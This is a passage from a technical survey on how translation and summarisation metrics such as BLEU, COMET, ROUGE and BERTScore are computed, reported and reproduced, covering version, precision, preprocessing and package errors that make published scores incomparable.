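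Cavalin and colleagues also printed a SacreBLEU signature, but their main experiment may contain an error that no signature could reveal. They scored 492 sets of WMT outputs in three ways: ordinary BLEU over the whole test set, the average of single-sentence BLEU scores, and the average over 1,000 random resamples of the test set. Ordinary BLEU averaged 29 and the resampled scores averaged 43, with a correlation of only 0.53 between them. They conclude that ordinary BLEU is statistically no better than scoring a single sentence, and they urge researchers to stop using it.

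This is hard to believe, because each redraw is scored with ordinary BLEU on the same sentences, with some repeated and others left out, so the average over many redraws should be close to the ordinary score. A computing error seems likelier, perhaps code that scored only a small part of each test set, which would also explain why the results resembled those for a single sentence. Averaging sentence scores may still be a good idea, since it stops long sentences from dominating. But if some papers adopted it, "BLEU" would again refer to two different calculations, and the signature has no field to show which one was used.

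These habits have spread beyond translation research. Marie reports in Kaitchup's *12 Critical Flaws of BLEU* that evaluations of GPT-3, the speech recogniser Whisper and the NLLB models also compared BLEU scores that were not comparable.

### Copied scores and significance tests

Marie and colleagues believe that SacreBLEU "can only be a patch" for questionable evaluation. Their main argument is that researchers can't run a significance test against a score copied from another paper, which is correct for the paired tests that translation researchers use. SacreBLEU can ensure that a half-point lead over a copied score doesn't come from tokenisation, but not that the lead would hold on a different sample of sentences.

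Copying only partly explains why the tests disappeared. Marie and colleagues report that the large majority of papers ran no test, especially after 2016, while fewer than 40% copied scores even in the last two years of the survey. Many authors must therefore have had both systems' translations and skipped the test anyway. They judged by the size of the difference instead, calling it "small" or "large" although there is no agreed scale.

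Besides making copied scores comparable, SacreBLEU now lets researchers run significance tests against the WMT entries that it downloads. These tests require a system's translations, so researchers cannot run them against a system whose developers reported its score in a paper but neither entered it in a contest nor released its outputs.

A significance test can help show whether a lead depends on the choice of test sentences, but not whether training the same system again would give the same lead, because it treats both sets of translations as given. When Meoli and Wdowiak repeated a training run, the scores differed by up to about 0.2 BLEU into English and 0.5 into Sicilian, and a repeat of a later, longer recipe differed by 0.42 into English. For this reason, they treat a gain of 0.61 into English from an extra training stage as uncertain, although a test on the two sets of translations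 alone could have found it significant.

The case for SacreBLEU is that researchers will go on copying scores, because rebuilding someone else's system takes a lot of work and papers often omit the necessary details. A shared implementation removes an error that can reach two or three points, which is larger than many of the improvements that papers report. Marie and colleagues partly accept this. They advise against comparing copied scores, but allow it where it is unavoidable if a tool such as SacreBLEU has computed all the scores in the same way and the details are published. A paper that meets these conditions gets the full point in their marking scheme. "Patch" seems a fair word for what the tool does for the worst papers in the survey, which would still have had different data, one metric and no significance test. But the word understates the tool's value to careful researchers who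 can't obtain a competitor's outputs.

### Why BLEU outlasted better metrics

Between 2010 and 2020, researchers proposed at least 108 new translation metrics, 29 at the surveyed conferences and the others at WMT's yearly contest for metrics. Their developers typically showed that the metrics agreed with human judgement better than BLEU did. Yet 89% of the metrics never appeared in a translation paper at the surveyed conferences, apart from the papers that introduced them, and only chrF and RIBES appeared in more than two.

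Marie and colleagues assume that authors keep using BLEU so that their results are somewhat comparable with earlier work, or because differences in BLEU feel easier to interpret than differences in a rarely used metric. Reviewers may also pressure authors to use it. In a public collection of ACL 2017 reviews, one reviewer was suspicious of a paper because it gave METEOR scores but no BLEU scores.

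The timing gives little support to the idea that SacreBLEU prolonged the use of BLEU by making it more respectable, because the share of papers using BLEU was stable from 2010, long before the tool existed. SacreBLEU also computes chrF, but only 30 of the 345 papers that Cavalin and colleagues examined reported it, so ease of computation was evidently not what kept researchers with BLEU. The many BLEU scores already in print are a better explanation, because a researcher who switches metrics loses the ready-made comparison with them. A standard tool may strengthen the incentive to stay with BLEU a little by making the old scores safer to reuse.

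Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, measured how often automatic metrics prefer the same translation system as human judges. Their study at Microsoft used 2.3 million human ratings of sentences from 4,380 systems. Across 3,344 pairs of systems, BLEU agreed with the judges on 74.6%, chrF on 75.6%, and COMET, which is itself a trained model, on 83.4%. Guessing would agree on half. Some of the disagreements involve systems of nearly equal quality. On the 1,717 pairs where the judges saw a significant difference, BLEU agreed with them on 88.2% and chrF on 89.5%.

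So chrF would have been only slightly better than BLEU at ranking systems, although it is much less sensitive to tokenisation. It was worse on 78 pairs of systems that translated parliamentary discussions, with 57.7% against BLEU's 61.5%. The larger loss came from not using learned metrics, but most of those appeared only towards the end of the decade that Marie and colleagues surveyed.

Kocmi and colleagues conclude that relying on BLEU alone held back better models and led to bad decisions about which ones to deploy. In a 2022 result that Marie cites in Kaitchup, Freitag and colleagues tuned translation systems to score well on BLEURT, another learned metric. Human judges found the translations significantly better, but their BLEU score fell by 8.9 points, so a team that looked only at BLEU would have rejected the improvement.

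Kocmi and colleagues advise researchers to use COMET as the main metric and chrF as a second one, to run a paired significance test, and to publish their outputs on public test sets so that others can compute new scores. Their own study used proprietary Microsoft test sets, so they released the human ratings, metric scores and code, but not the translations.

Change has been slow. The 769-paper study won an outstanding paper award at ACL 2021, according to Machine Translation Weekly's *The Incredibility of MT Evaluation* (2021), but COMET appears in only 36 of the 345 papers from 2020 to 2023.

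Researchers have a practical reason to keep using BLEU and chrF for many languages. Learned metrics cover roughly a hundred languages, and Cavalin and colleagues point out that thousands of others have too little data for them. *BM25-Augmented Many-Shot Translation for Low-Resource North-Eastern Indian Languages* (2026) describes an entry in WMT's 2026 contest for languages of north-eastern India. The system looks up similar translated sentences and gives them to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as examples. Across 19 translation tasks, it had the best BLEU score in nine and the best chrF++ score in eleven, so the winner must have depended on the metric in at least two tasks. Its developers describe its margins as small.

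### What the WMT contests contribute

The design of WMT's yearly contests avoids several of these problems. The organisers release a new test set, participants translate it within about two weeks, and the organisers evaluate all the translations in the same way. One stated aim of the general translation task is to provide scores as a basis of comparison for future research (WMT, 2026). WMT also publishes the participants' translations, usually with the source texts, references and human ratings. This allowed Marie and colleagues to rescore two of the 2020 entries under five kinds of preprocessing, and Cavalin and colleagues to rescore 492 sets of outputs, without running a translation system.

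Published outputs also let researchers test new metrics on old translations. The organisers of the 2022 metrics contest gave participants translations and references, and recommended a shared program for measuring how well a metric agrees with human ratings. WMT (2022) calls it "the sacreBLEU for metric developers". Correlations, like BLEU scores, depend on details of the calculation, so metric developers also needed a standard implementation.

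Contests usually don't reveal why the winning system translates best. Participants in the 2026 general task could train on any data. A separate track limits models to fewer than 20 billion parameters and requires participants to release the weights, but it still lets them train on different texts. A win therefore can't establish that a particular method is better. Marie and colleagues criticised papers for making that claim after comparing systems trained on different data.

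The contests also leave out most published systems, though the organisers now collect some translations themselves. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025) covers 60 systems. Participants submitted 36, and the organisers collected translations from the other 24, including language models and online translation services. The saved translations can be scored later, which is especially useful for commercial systems because their owners can change them at any time.

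WMT has moved further away from automatic scores. In 2025, the organisers sent participants a preliminary ranking based on automatic metrics, but warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that it might favour systems that generate several candidate translations and choose among them with an automatic quality estimate. The official ranking would come from human judges, who covered half of that year's 30 language pairs. For 2026, the organisers decided not to publish a preliminary automatic ranking and planned to have human judges evaluate every system except obvious failures. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a paper on a family of translation models, cites the resulting findings under the subtitle "Contrastive dynamic human evaluation at scale".

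The 2026 contest also changed the references, on which BLEU depends. Many language pairs have no human reference, and the organisers encouraged translators to start from machine output and correct it. WMT (2026) told participants in its metrics contest that any references would be corrected machine translations or translations that a program had selected and reviewed. Researchers can't compute BLEU without a reference, and if the reference began as one system's draft, the score may favour that system, a bias that Popović and colleagues demonstrated in 2016. SacreBLEU can make sure that everyone uses the same reference file, but everyone's scores would then share the same bias.

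## COMET: a translation metric that is itself a trained model

COMET scores translations with a neural network that users download and run, rather than by counting matching words. It takes plain text, and its tokeniser comes with the model, so the settings that SacreBLEU was built to control hardly matter. But running the network involves other settings, and papers have left those out too.

### How COMET turns a translation into a score

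In *COMET*, Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) at the translation company Unbabel trained a model to predict the rating a person would give a translation. They started from a language model that could already represent text in many languages.

COMET takes the source sentence, the system's output and a human reference as input. The language model computes an embedding for every token, and a pooling step combines these into one embedding per text. COMET then compares the output's embedding with those of the source and the reference, and a small neural network turns the result into a single score. Training adjusts the weights to bring this score close to the human rating of the same translation. *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020) also describes a variant trained to rank translations instead of rating them.

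Rei and colleagues trained three versions of COMET, each on a different kind of human judgement: direct ratings from 0 to 100, the number of edits a person needed to repair the translation, and MQM, in which annotators mark each error and its severity. Most of the ratings available for training such metrics are direct ratings from the WMT contests. Another version, COMETKiwi, scores translations without a reference, using only the source text.

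The current checkpoints normally return scores between 0 and 1, and a test set's score is the mean of its segment scores. A long sentence therefore counts no more than a short one, unlike in BLEU.

Anyone with the BLEU formula and the tokenised text can check a score by hand, but a COMET score depends on which set of trained weights produced it, and Unbabel has published many sets. Unbabel's *COMET* repository includes xCOMET, which also marks minor, major and critical errors in the translation, and DocCOMET, which takes the surrounding text into account. A COMET score is therefore hard to interpret without the name of the checkpoint, just as a BLEU score is without the tokeniser.

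### Package version and numerical precision

In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024), Zouhar, Chen and colleagues tested nine ways COMET scores could go wrong. They mostly used translations from the 2023 WMT contest and two checkpoints from 2022, the reference-based COMET-22 and its counterpart COMETKiwi.

Zouhar and colleagues first tested the effect of the software version. The official COMET package needs Python 3.8 or later. Under Python 3.7, the usual installation command silently installs version 1.1.2, while newer Pythons get 2.2.2. They used the same checkpoint under both versions to score the output of Online-A, an anonymised online translation service. The English–German score rose from 0.796 with the old package to 0.837 with the new one, while the English–Chinese score fell from 0.911 to 0.862. Scores for the two directions into English changed by less than 0.01.

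So a researcher who compared their own English–Chinese score with one copied from a group using an old installation could see a loss of almost 0.05 even if the translations were identical. As with BLEU's tokenisers, no fixed correction would remove the difference.

The other technical setting is precision, the number of bits the computer uses for each number in the network. Lower precision saves time and memory. COMET didn't support lower precision by default, so Zouhar and colleagues changed the code slightly to test it. Going from 32 to 16 bits left every average score the same to three decimal places. On a graphics card, it cut the time for English–German from 113 seconds to 55, but for English–Chinese it saved only 9 seconds out of 111.

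Rounding COMET's weights to 8-bit integers worked very badly in a test on a CPU. In the table, agreement is the share of system pairs that COMET ranks in the same order as human raters do.

| Direction | Score, 32-bit | Score, 8-bit | Agreement, 32-bit | Agreement, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 0.822 | 0.852 | 0.885 | 0.385 |
| German–English | 0.841 | 0.860 | 0.901 | 0.516 |
| English–Chinese | 0.842 | 0.881 | 0.933 | 0.608 |
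| Chinese–English | 0.799 | 0.872 | 0.717 | 0.475 |

All four scores go up, so a careless user would have no reason to suspect a problem. But the ranking of systems becomes about as accurate as guessing, and less accurate than guessing for English–German. The average error on single segments hardly changes for that language pair (10.4 against 10.8 on a 100-point scale), so a quick check against human ratings could also miss the problem.

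### Empty outputs and the wrong language

BLEU scores an empty translation as zero, but COMET-22 gave files of empty lines average scores between 0.335 and 0.392, depending on the translation direction. COMETKiwi gave them 0.537 for German–English. COMET's training data probably contained no empty translations, so the model could not learn that they are worthless.

In rare cases, an empty line scored higher than a real translation of the same sentence. This happened with COMET-22 for 6 of Online-A's 2,075 English–Chinese segments, and with COMETKiwi for 8 of 550 German–English ones. These cases are too few to distort an average much. The larger risk is that a system fails on many inputs and still receives a third of a point for each failure.

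Output in the wrong language is harder to spot. Online-A had translated the same English texts into Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese, so Zouhar and colleagues could swap the files and score, for example, the Ukrainian translations as if they were Russian.

| What COMET-22 scored | English–Russian | English–Ukrainian | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation in the right language | 0.853 | 0.832 | 0.862 |
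| Translation in Russian | | 0.807 | 0.655 |
| Translation in Ukrainian | 0.797 | | 0.644 |
| Translation in Chinese | 0.536 | 0.540 | |
| Unrelated sentences in the right language | 0.463 | 0.472 | 0.435 |
| Empty lines | 0.316 | 0.329 | 0.391 |

A Russian reader who received Ukrainian text would consider the system broken, but the COMET score drops by only 0.056, barely more than the English–Chinese gap between the two package versions. Language models used for translation do sometimes answer in the wrong language. Zouhar and colleagues recommend running a language identifier, setting the scores of empty and wrong-language outputs to zero before averaging, and also computing BLEU or chrF as a check.

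More recent metrics have a related weakness. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) kept the translation fixed and damaged the reference instead. They tested xCOMET-XXL and MetricX-24-XXL, a learned metric from Google, on translations from English into German, Chinese and Korean. When they replaced the reference with one in a third language, xCOMET gave the translation a better score on 12% of segments, and MetricX did so on 14%. On average, the foreign reference worsened a translation's MetricX score by 0.8 points, while a reference full of typing errors worsened it by 8.1. ChrF almost never gave a translation a better score with the foreign reference.

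COMET's tolerance of differences in language lets a Spanish translation pass as a German one. That tolerance is in one way right for a multilingual metric, since a Spanish sentence with the right meaning is still some evidence about a German translation.

### Biases that come from the training data

The human ratings used to train COMET differ a lot between language pairs. In WMT's data up to 2023, the average rating was 0.51 for German–Czech and 0.91 for Hindi–Bengali. Contest entries were better for some pairs, and raters may have been stricter for others. A model trained on all these ratings can learn to score a Hindi–Bengali translation highly because of its language pair rather than its quality.

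Zouhar and colleagues tested this by retraining COMET on altered data. Trained on all the ratings, the model scored their English–Chinese test translations at 0.770. Removing the worst-rated quarter of the English–Chinese training examples raised the score for the same translations to 0.789, and removing the best-rated quarter instead lowered it to 0.751. Removing the poor English–Chinese examples also raised the English–German score, from 0.770 to 0.783, although the German data had not changed.

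In another experiment, they put the contest year in front of each training translation. Ratings had averaged 0.721 in 2019 and 0.749 in 2021. The same set of test translations then scored 0.737 when labelled "2019" and 0.749 when labelled "2021". The set-up is artificial, but subject matter and style could work as labels in the same way without a developer noticing.

COMET scores for different language pairs are therefore not comparable. Zouhar and colleagues object to the common practice of averaging them over many pairs, because a single unusual translation direction can decide the result. They suggest also counting the directions in which one system beats another.

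The style of the reference also affects the scores. Replacing the official English–German references with heavily paraphrased ones lowered the scores sharply but hardly changed the order of the systems (a rank correlation of 0.98). A change of reference would therefore invalidate comparisons with a score copied from another paper, but not comparisons within one paper. This matters in practice now that many of WMT's references start from machine output.

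### sacreCOMET and what its signature covers

Zouhar and colleagues checked whether authors name the COMET model they used. From about 1,100 papers that cite COMET, they obtained PDFs of 417 from 2021 to 2024. They searched these automatically for COMET scores in tables and for a model name, then checked by hand. Fifty papers (12%) reported COMET scores without naming the model. Zouhar and colleagues call this a lower bound. The count does not include papers that named the model but omitted the package version.

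Most authors also cited only the 2020 paper, whichever checkpoint they had used. This is understandable, since Unbabel's documentation for *COMET* gives that paper as the one to cite.

Zouhar and colleagues released a package, sacreCOMET, with a function for each of these problems. Given a model's name, it prints a link to the right paper and a citation. It also prints a signature, such as `Python3.11.8|Comet2.2.2|fp32|unite-mup`, which lists the Python version, the COMET version, the precision (here 32 bits) and the checkpoint. With this information, another researcher can set up the same metric and avoid both the version error and the 8-bit error.

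SacreBLEU prints its signature in the same step that computes the score, whereas sacreCOMET only generates a signature and relies partly on what the user enters. It detects the installed versions, but the user types in the model and the precision and could get either wrong. Zouhar and colleagues found that loading COMET's weights directly in 16-bit form still resulted in a 32-bit run. The two precisions give the same scores, so this mistake is harmless, but it shows how a user could report the wrong setting in good faith. The recorded versions could also be wrong if an author scores on a server and later runs sacreCOMET on a laptop.

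The signature doesn't include the test set or the references, or show whether empty outputs were set to zero. It also has no field for multiple references. COMET accepts only one reference, and researchers with two have taken the higher score, averaged the scores, or combined six passes with the texts in different roles. Zouhar and colleagues found no consistently best method. For Chinese–English with MQM ratings, the six-pass method raised agreement with human rankings from 0.783 to 0.950, while for English–Chinese with direct ratings, taking the higher score lowered agreement from 0.933 to 0.867. "COMET with two references" is therefore ambiguous even with a signature. More fields or a sentence in the paper could supply all the missing information.

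More fields wouldn't help with the biases, because two groups with the same signature get the same biased score.

Evidence about reporting since 2024 is patchy. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) names the two COMET checkpoints it uses as baselines but gives no package version or precision. Kim and colleagues list the model and tokeniser for each metric in an appendix. Naming the checkpoint removes the largest ambiguity, and the remaining ones should rarely matter with a current installation at normal precision. But readers have to assume that the installation was current.

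### Systems optimised towards the metric

A reproducible COMET score can still mislead if developers used COMET to build the system being scored. They can filter training data with it or use it as the training objective. They can also use it to choose the output without changing the model, most commonly through minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. In MBR decoding, the system generates many candidate translations, COMET scores each one using the others as references, and the system outputs the candidate with the highest average score.

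Optimising towards a metric can give better translations, as it did in the BLEURT experiment by Freitag and colleagues, but it also favours translations that the metric overrates. Zouhar and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Yan and colleagues in which a model trained towards COMET learned to produce "universal translations", texts that score well regardless of the source sentence. A less extreme case is Tower-70B, Unbabel's own entry in the 2024 WMT contest. It used MBR and came first on all the automatic metrics, but its lead was much less clear with human judges.

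COMET can't distinguish a real gain from an exploited weakness because it can't detect its own errors. A signature doesn't help, since it records how the authors scored the translations but not how the system chose them. Zouhar and colleagues ask authors to disclose MBR and to develop systems with several metrics that have different errors. If a system used COMET for decoding, readers should look for human ratings, or at least a metric from a different family.

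The same contamination could reach the training data of future metrics. Some annotation campaigns now show human raters the output of a quality estimator to speed up their work. If the raters follow it too readily, later metrics will learn from ratings that an earlier metric influenced.

### Learned metrics in 2026

COMET-22 is still in use four years after its release. WMT listed it among the baselines for its 2026 contest in predicting translation quality, and the 2026 speech translation contest has a COMETKiwi-22 baseline that works from transcripts, according to IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*. COMET-22 does not do well in the official WMT results, which *Hy-MT3* reprints for eight priority language pairs. The segment column shows how closely differences between a metric's scores follow differences between human ratings, and the system column shows how well the metric ranks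 whole systems.

| Evaluator | Segments | Systems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, prompted as a judge | 0.736 | 0.924 | 0.830 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 | 0.746 |
| COMET-22 | 0.610 | 0.862 | 0.736 |
| BLEU on word pieces | 0.566 | 0.885 | 0.725 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.540 | 0.822 | 0.681 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | 0.426 | 0.724 | 0.575 |

COMET-22 narrowly beats chrF on segments but loses to it on systems, and the newer and much larger xCOMET-XXL does worse than both. This seems to reverse the result of the Microsoft study by Kocmi and colleagues, where COMET was well ahead of chrF, but the test was hard for learned metrics. The eight pairs include English–Northern Sámi, and Northern Sámi has very little data. The segments were several sentences long, whereas the WMT ratings from before 2025 covered single sentences. Many references were also corrected machine output. The results don't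 separate the effects of these factors, but they fit the finding by Zouhar and colleagues that a trained metric is most reliable on material like its training data. For a new language or a new kind of text, computing chrF as well is an easy safeguard.

The weights of the main learned metrics are available to outsiders. Unbabel has released COMET-22 and two sizes of xCOMET, and researchers outside Google, including Kim and colleagues, can run MetricX-24. *PEAR* (2026) introduces a newer metric with released code and checkpoints. It reads a source sentence with two translations and predicts how much better one is than the other. This mode gives no score for a single system, so comparing a new system with an old one requires the old system's outputs, not just a score copied from an earlier paper. PEAR can also compare each system with a human reference, which takes less computation and gives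 each system a score that later papers can copy.

Its developers also recommend PEAR for MBR decoding, so systems optimised towards it will presumably follow.

Translation developers are moving to general-purpose language models as judges. The Hy-MT3 team reports no COMET scores, arguing that neural metrics struggle to separate strong systems. It instead averages the grades that two language models give using a rubric, and counts empty outputs as zero, as Zouhar and colleagues advise for COMET. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) describes another contest entry whose developers relied on a language model's grades because the human results weren't out yet. A company can change a judge it hosts online without notice, whereas downloaded COMET weights stay fixed. This is a reason to prefer open judges, which may be good enough. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues report that open models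 with fewer than 30 billion parameters agree with human rankings of systems better than traditional neural metrics do.

Changing the evaluator doesn't remove the incentive to optimise for it. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) generated a pool of translations for each segment, had language models compare them in pairs, and submitted the one that won the most comparisons. WMT's human raters can judge such a system fairly, but scoring it with a similar language model would give it the same kind of advantage that Tower-70B had with COMET.

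## ROUGE and BERT-based metrics for generated text

Researchers mostly score generated summaries, image captions and similar texts with ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004. Like BLEU, ROUGE counts words that an output shares with a human reference. Lin's own program, ROUGE-1.5.5, could have kept scores comparable, as evalb did for parsing. But most researchers used other packages, and few wrote down their settings.

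### What ROUGE counts

ROUGE-1 compares single words and ROUGE-2 compares pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. Each variant has a recall (the share of the reference that also occurs in the output), a precision and an F1 score. The "RO" in the name stands for "recall-oriented", but most summarisation papers now report F1.

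Recall alone favours long summaries, since a system that copied the whole article would score almost perfectly. An early contest, DUC 2004, cut some summaries off at 75 characters. ROUGE-1.5.5 still has options to truncate texts to a number of words or bytes. It can also strip word endings (stemming), so that "floods" and "flooding" both become "flood", and remove common words such as "in" and "the" (stopwords).

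These options change the scores a lot in a short example where the reference is "Floods closed rail bridges in the city" and the output is "Flooding closed bridges in the city on Monday".

| Setting | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, no other options | 66.7 | 46.2 | 66.7 |
| F1 with stemming | 80.0 | 61.5 | 80.0 |
| F1 with stopwords removed | 60.0 | 25.0 | 60.0 |
| Recall, no other options | 71.4 | 50.0 | 71.4 |

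Like BLEU, ROUGE rewards shared wording whether or not the facts are right. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) gives an example in which a factually wrong answer about Apollo 11 outscores a correct paraphrase.

In *Rogue Scores*, Grusky (2023) measured how the options change the scores of Lead-3, a baseline that returns the first three sentences of an article. The test set came from CNN / Daily Mail, a collection of 300,000 English news articles whose bullet-point highlights serve as reference summaries. The table shows the changes relative to F1 with no extra options.

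| Change | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stemming | +1.68 | +0.54 | +1.31 |
| Stopwords removed | −2.21 | −0.58 | −0.99 |
| Recall reported instead of F1 | +10.88 | +5.00 | +9.92 |
| Sentences split at every full stop | none | none | −3.44 |
| No sentence boundaries | none | none | −11.17 |

For comparison, the top five models on this test set differed by an average of 0.50 on ROUGE-1 and 0.18 on ROUGE-2. Stemming alone changes scores by about three times as much, and Grusky suspects that roughly half of published scores use it. The last two rows affect only ROUGE-L, because ROUGE-1.5.5 looks for common subsequences of words one reference sentence at a time, so sentence boundaries must be marked.

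### A review of 2,834 papers

Grusky searched about 100,000 papers published at language processing and machine learning conferences through 2022 and found 2,834 that computed ROUGE scores. Only 5% of them listed their ROUGE settings, and 35% cited a software package. A third released code, but only 12% released code with a usable ROUGE evaluation.

Grusky counted a paper as reproducible if it cited a package and its settings, cited a package that has no settings to choose, or released complete evaluation code. Only 568 papers (20%) qualified. The test was lenient, because Grusky read the code but did not run it.

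Grusky compares the 20% with the 39% of psychology studies that a 2015 project replicated, but the two figures measure different things. The psychologists repeated experiments and checked whether the results held up, whereas Grusky checked whether a paper gave enough information for anyone to try. Many of the other 80% may report correct scores but leave out the information needed to confirm them.

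### Errors in the packages

Grusky also tested 17 packages that papers in the review had cited at least twice, comparing their scores for Lead-3 summaries of about 13,000 articles with those from ROUGE-1.5.5. Nobody had done this before, although researchers had been citing some of the packages for years. Only one package scored everything correctly, and its developers distribute it with a second version of the same name that gives incorrect ROUGE-L scores for 97% of summaries.

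Of the 999 papers that cited a package, 755 cited one that contains errors. Grusky estimates that more than 2,000 papers in the review used faulty packages, assuming that authors who cited no package chose theirs in much the same way.

"Error" here means any difference from ROUGE-1.5.5 on any summary, and the results show how often a package differs but not by how much. Some errors don't affect some users. A popular wrapper, cited in 125 papers, always applies stemming, so its scores are exactly right for anyone who wanted stemming. Google's package, cited in 183 papers, gets ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 right on every summary when stemming is off, and ROUGE-L too if the user picks a non-default option that respects sentence boundaries. So 755 is an upper limit on the wrong scores among these papers, and the true number could be much lower.

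Other errors are more serious. Microsoft's package, the most cited with 221 papers, computes an F-score that gives recall more weight than precision. The general formula is

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

and β is 1 for the usual F1, while Microsoft's package sets it to 1.2. On Lead-3 this adds 1.33 points to ROUGE-1 and 1.21 to ROUGE-L. Grusky concludes from the package's version history that its developers confused two of ROUGE-1.5.5's parameters. A comment in the code credits the value to a discussion with Hovey, one of Lin's early collaborators on ROUGE, so the choice may have been deliberate.

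According to Grusky, nearly every paper on image captioning now reports this score, so captioning results are roughly comparable with one another, even though readers will mistake the score for a different one. Comparing a captioning score with one from another package causes problems.

Some packages also changed over time. The package *files2rouge* had no stemming before October 2019, then offered it as an option, and has applied it by default since August 2020. BART, a language model that Facebook released in that period, seems to have been evaluated with stemming off. Rerunning that evaluation with the current version and default settings will give higher scores. In translation, the version number in SacreBLEU's signature would have revealed such a change.

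Different settings may have changed the ranking of well-known models. The published ROUGE-1 scores on CNN / Daily Mail are 44.16 for BART and 44.17 for PEGASUS, a summarisation model from Google, but only the PEGASUS score was computed with stemming. If stemming raised BART's score as much as it raised Lead-3's, BART would lead by more than a point and a half.

To show how large such errors can be, Grusky presented a "model" called Rogue-3 with a ROUGE-1 score of 73.89, when the best published system had 47.78. Rogue-3 was actually Lead-3, which scores 40.34 when evaluated properly. The difference came from a package that treats every character as a word, and two English texts share far more letter sequences than words. The package runs ROUGE-1.5.5 internally, so Grusky could truthfully have claimed to use the official program. A reader would notice a score of 74 but would not notice an error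 of one or two points.

Funkquist, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2022) came across the problem while building *CiteBench*, a benchmark for systems that write a scientific paper's descriptions of earlier work. When they replaced Hugging Face's ROUGE package with *files2rouge*, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores rose by about 3 points, mainly because *files2rouge* applies stemming by default and the Hugging Face package does not. Tokenisation and stopword removal also affected the scores.

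Three points is a large difference on this task. On one of the benchmark's datasets, the best trained model scored 16.53 on ROUGE-L, and a simple method that extracts existing sentences scored 14.24. For a three-sentence baseline on the same dataset, Funkquist and colleagues got 13.34, while an earlier paper by Lu and colleagues, who used *files2rouge*, had reported 18.82. The difference in packages probably explains more than half of that gap. A reader comparing the two papers would think that the old baseline beat every new model.

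### Metrics that compare embeddings

Newer metrics are designed to recognise paraphrases, which ROUGE and BLEU cannot do. The most popular, BERTScore, uses BERT or a similar language model to compute an embedding for every token in the output and the reference, then pairs each token with the most similar one in the other text. Precision is the average similarity over the output's tokens, and recall is the average over the reference's tokens. The final score is usually their F1.

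Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce the published results of four such metrics, mainly their correlations with human ratings of translations. Their correlations for BERTScore were all within about 0.003 of the published ones, but they had problems reproducing the results for MoverScore, BaryScore and SentSim.

One reason was preprocessing that the papers did not mention. Chen and colleagues reproduced MoverScore's correlations exactly for five of seven language pairs, but their correlations were about 0.01 lower for Finnish–English and about 0.03 lower for Latvian–English. MoverScore's developers told them privately that they had changed the preprocessing for those two pairs, a change that neither the paper nor the code documented.

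MoverScore preprocesses text more than the other metrics do. It drops punctuation, keeps only the first piece of any word that the tokeniser splits, and removes stopwords when scoring summaries. Chen and colleagues tried four stopword settings and found that a typical correlation of 0.7 could vary by 0.06 to 0.11 depending on the setting, while MoverScore's published lead over BERTScore was only 0.024. The default settings for punctuation and word pieces worked best for English translations, the only translations the original paper covered, but were best in only 2 of 16 cases for other languages.

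MoverScore also gives rare words more weight, and by default it calculates rarity from the references and outputs being scored. Two groups could therefore get different scores for the same sentence if they scored it alongside different texts. BERTScore has a similar option, but it calculates rarity from the references alone.

Missing code was another cause, and it affected more than MoverScore's results on image captions. The evaluation scripts for data-to-text systems were also missing, and Chen and colleagues obtained a correlation 27.8% below the published one. BaryScore's developers had not released the fine-tuned BERT model behind their best results, so Chen and colleagues used MoverScore's instead.

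Papers also reported scores that were too low for competing metrics, such as MoverScore in the BaryScore paper. That paper doesn't say which settings it used for MoverScore, so they may have been a poor choice. Researchers have less reason to look for mistakes in a rival's result than in their own, and a low score for a rival doesn't look suspicious to them.

The choice of test data had a similar effect. The three teams that proposed reference-based metrics each used different years of WMT data. When Chen and colleagues ran all three metrics with the same BERT model on the 2018 data, the oldest, BERTScore, came first and the newest, BaryScore, came last. The differences were small (0.354, 0.350 and 0.339), and the choice of BERT model seemed to matter more than the method of matching words.

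The last cause was that SentSim's evaluation used the wrong column of data. With the right column, the average correlation fell from 49.8 to 45.4, on a scale where 100 is perfect, but some language pairs changed much more. English–German dropped from 48.4 to 6.2, and Nepali–English rose from 39.2 to 57.1. SentSim's developers had copied the baseline scores from an earlier paper, so those were correct and only the scores they computed were wrong.

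Four metrics are too few to show how common such problems are. The problems concern claims about the metrics' quality, and a researcher can still compute comparable MoverScores for two systems. But anyone who chose MoverScore or BaryScore over BERTScore because of the published correlations did so on weak evidence.

Chen and colleagues partly credit BERTScore's better result to a string it prints, which does the same job as SacreBLEU's signature. One such string begins with `roberta-large_L17_no-idf`, which means that the embeddings came from layer 17 of the RoBERTa-large language model and that rare words received no extra weight. The rest records the versions of the package and the library that ran the model.

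### Why no tool became the standard

Several groups built tools that might have done for summarisation what SacreBLEU did for translation.

*SacreROUGE* (Deutsch and Roth, 2020) is a library that runs the official programs for many summarisation metrics through one Python interface. It also loads datasets of human ratings and measures how well a metric agrees with them, so much of it is for people who develop metrics. Its wrapper around ROUGE-1.5.5 is the one that passed all of Grusky's tests, and the faulty package of the same name is the library's own reimplementation of ROUGE.

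*CoTK* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2020), a toolkit mainly for systems that generate dialogue, takes an approach closer to SacreBLEU's signature. It attaches a hash, a short code computed from the data and settings, to every score, and two scores are comparable only if their codes match. In a demonstration, reordering the test data left all codes unchanged, while removing one example changed them all. A new tokeniser changed the code for perplexity, which depends on the model's tokens, but not the code for BLEU, because CoTK joins the tokens back into text and splits that text in a standard way. CoTK also never counts a placeholder for a rare word as a match, which prevents the inflated scores that Post measured.

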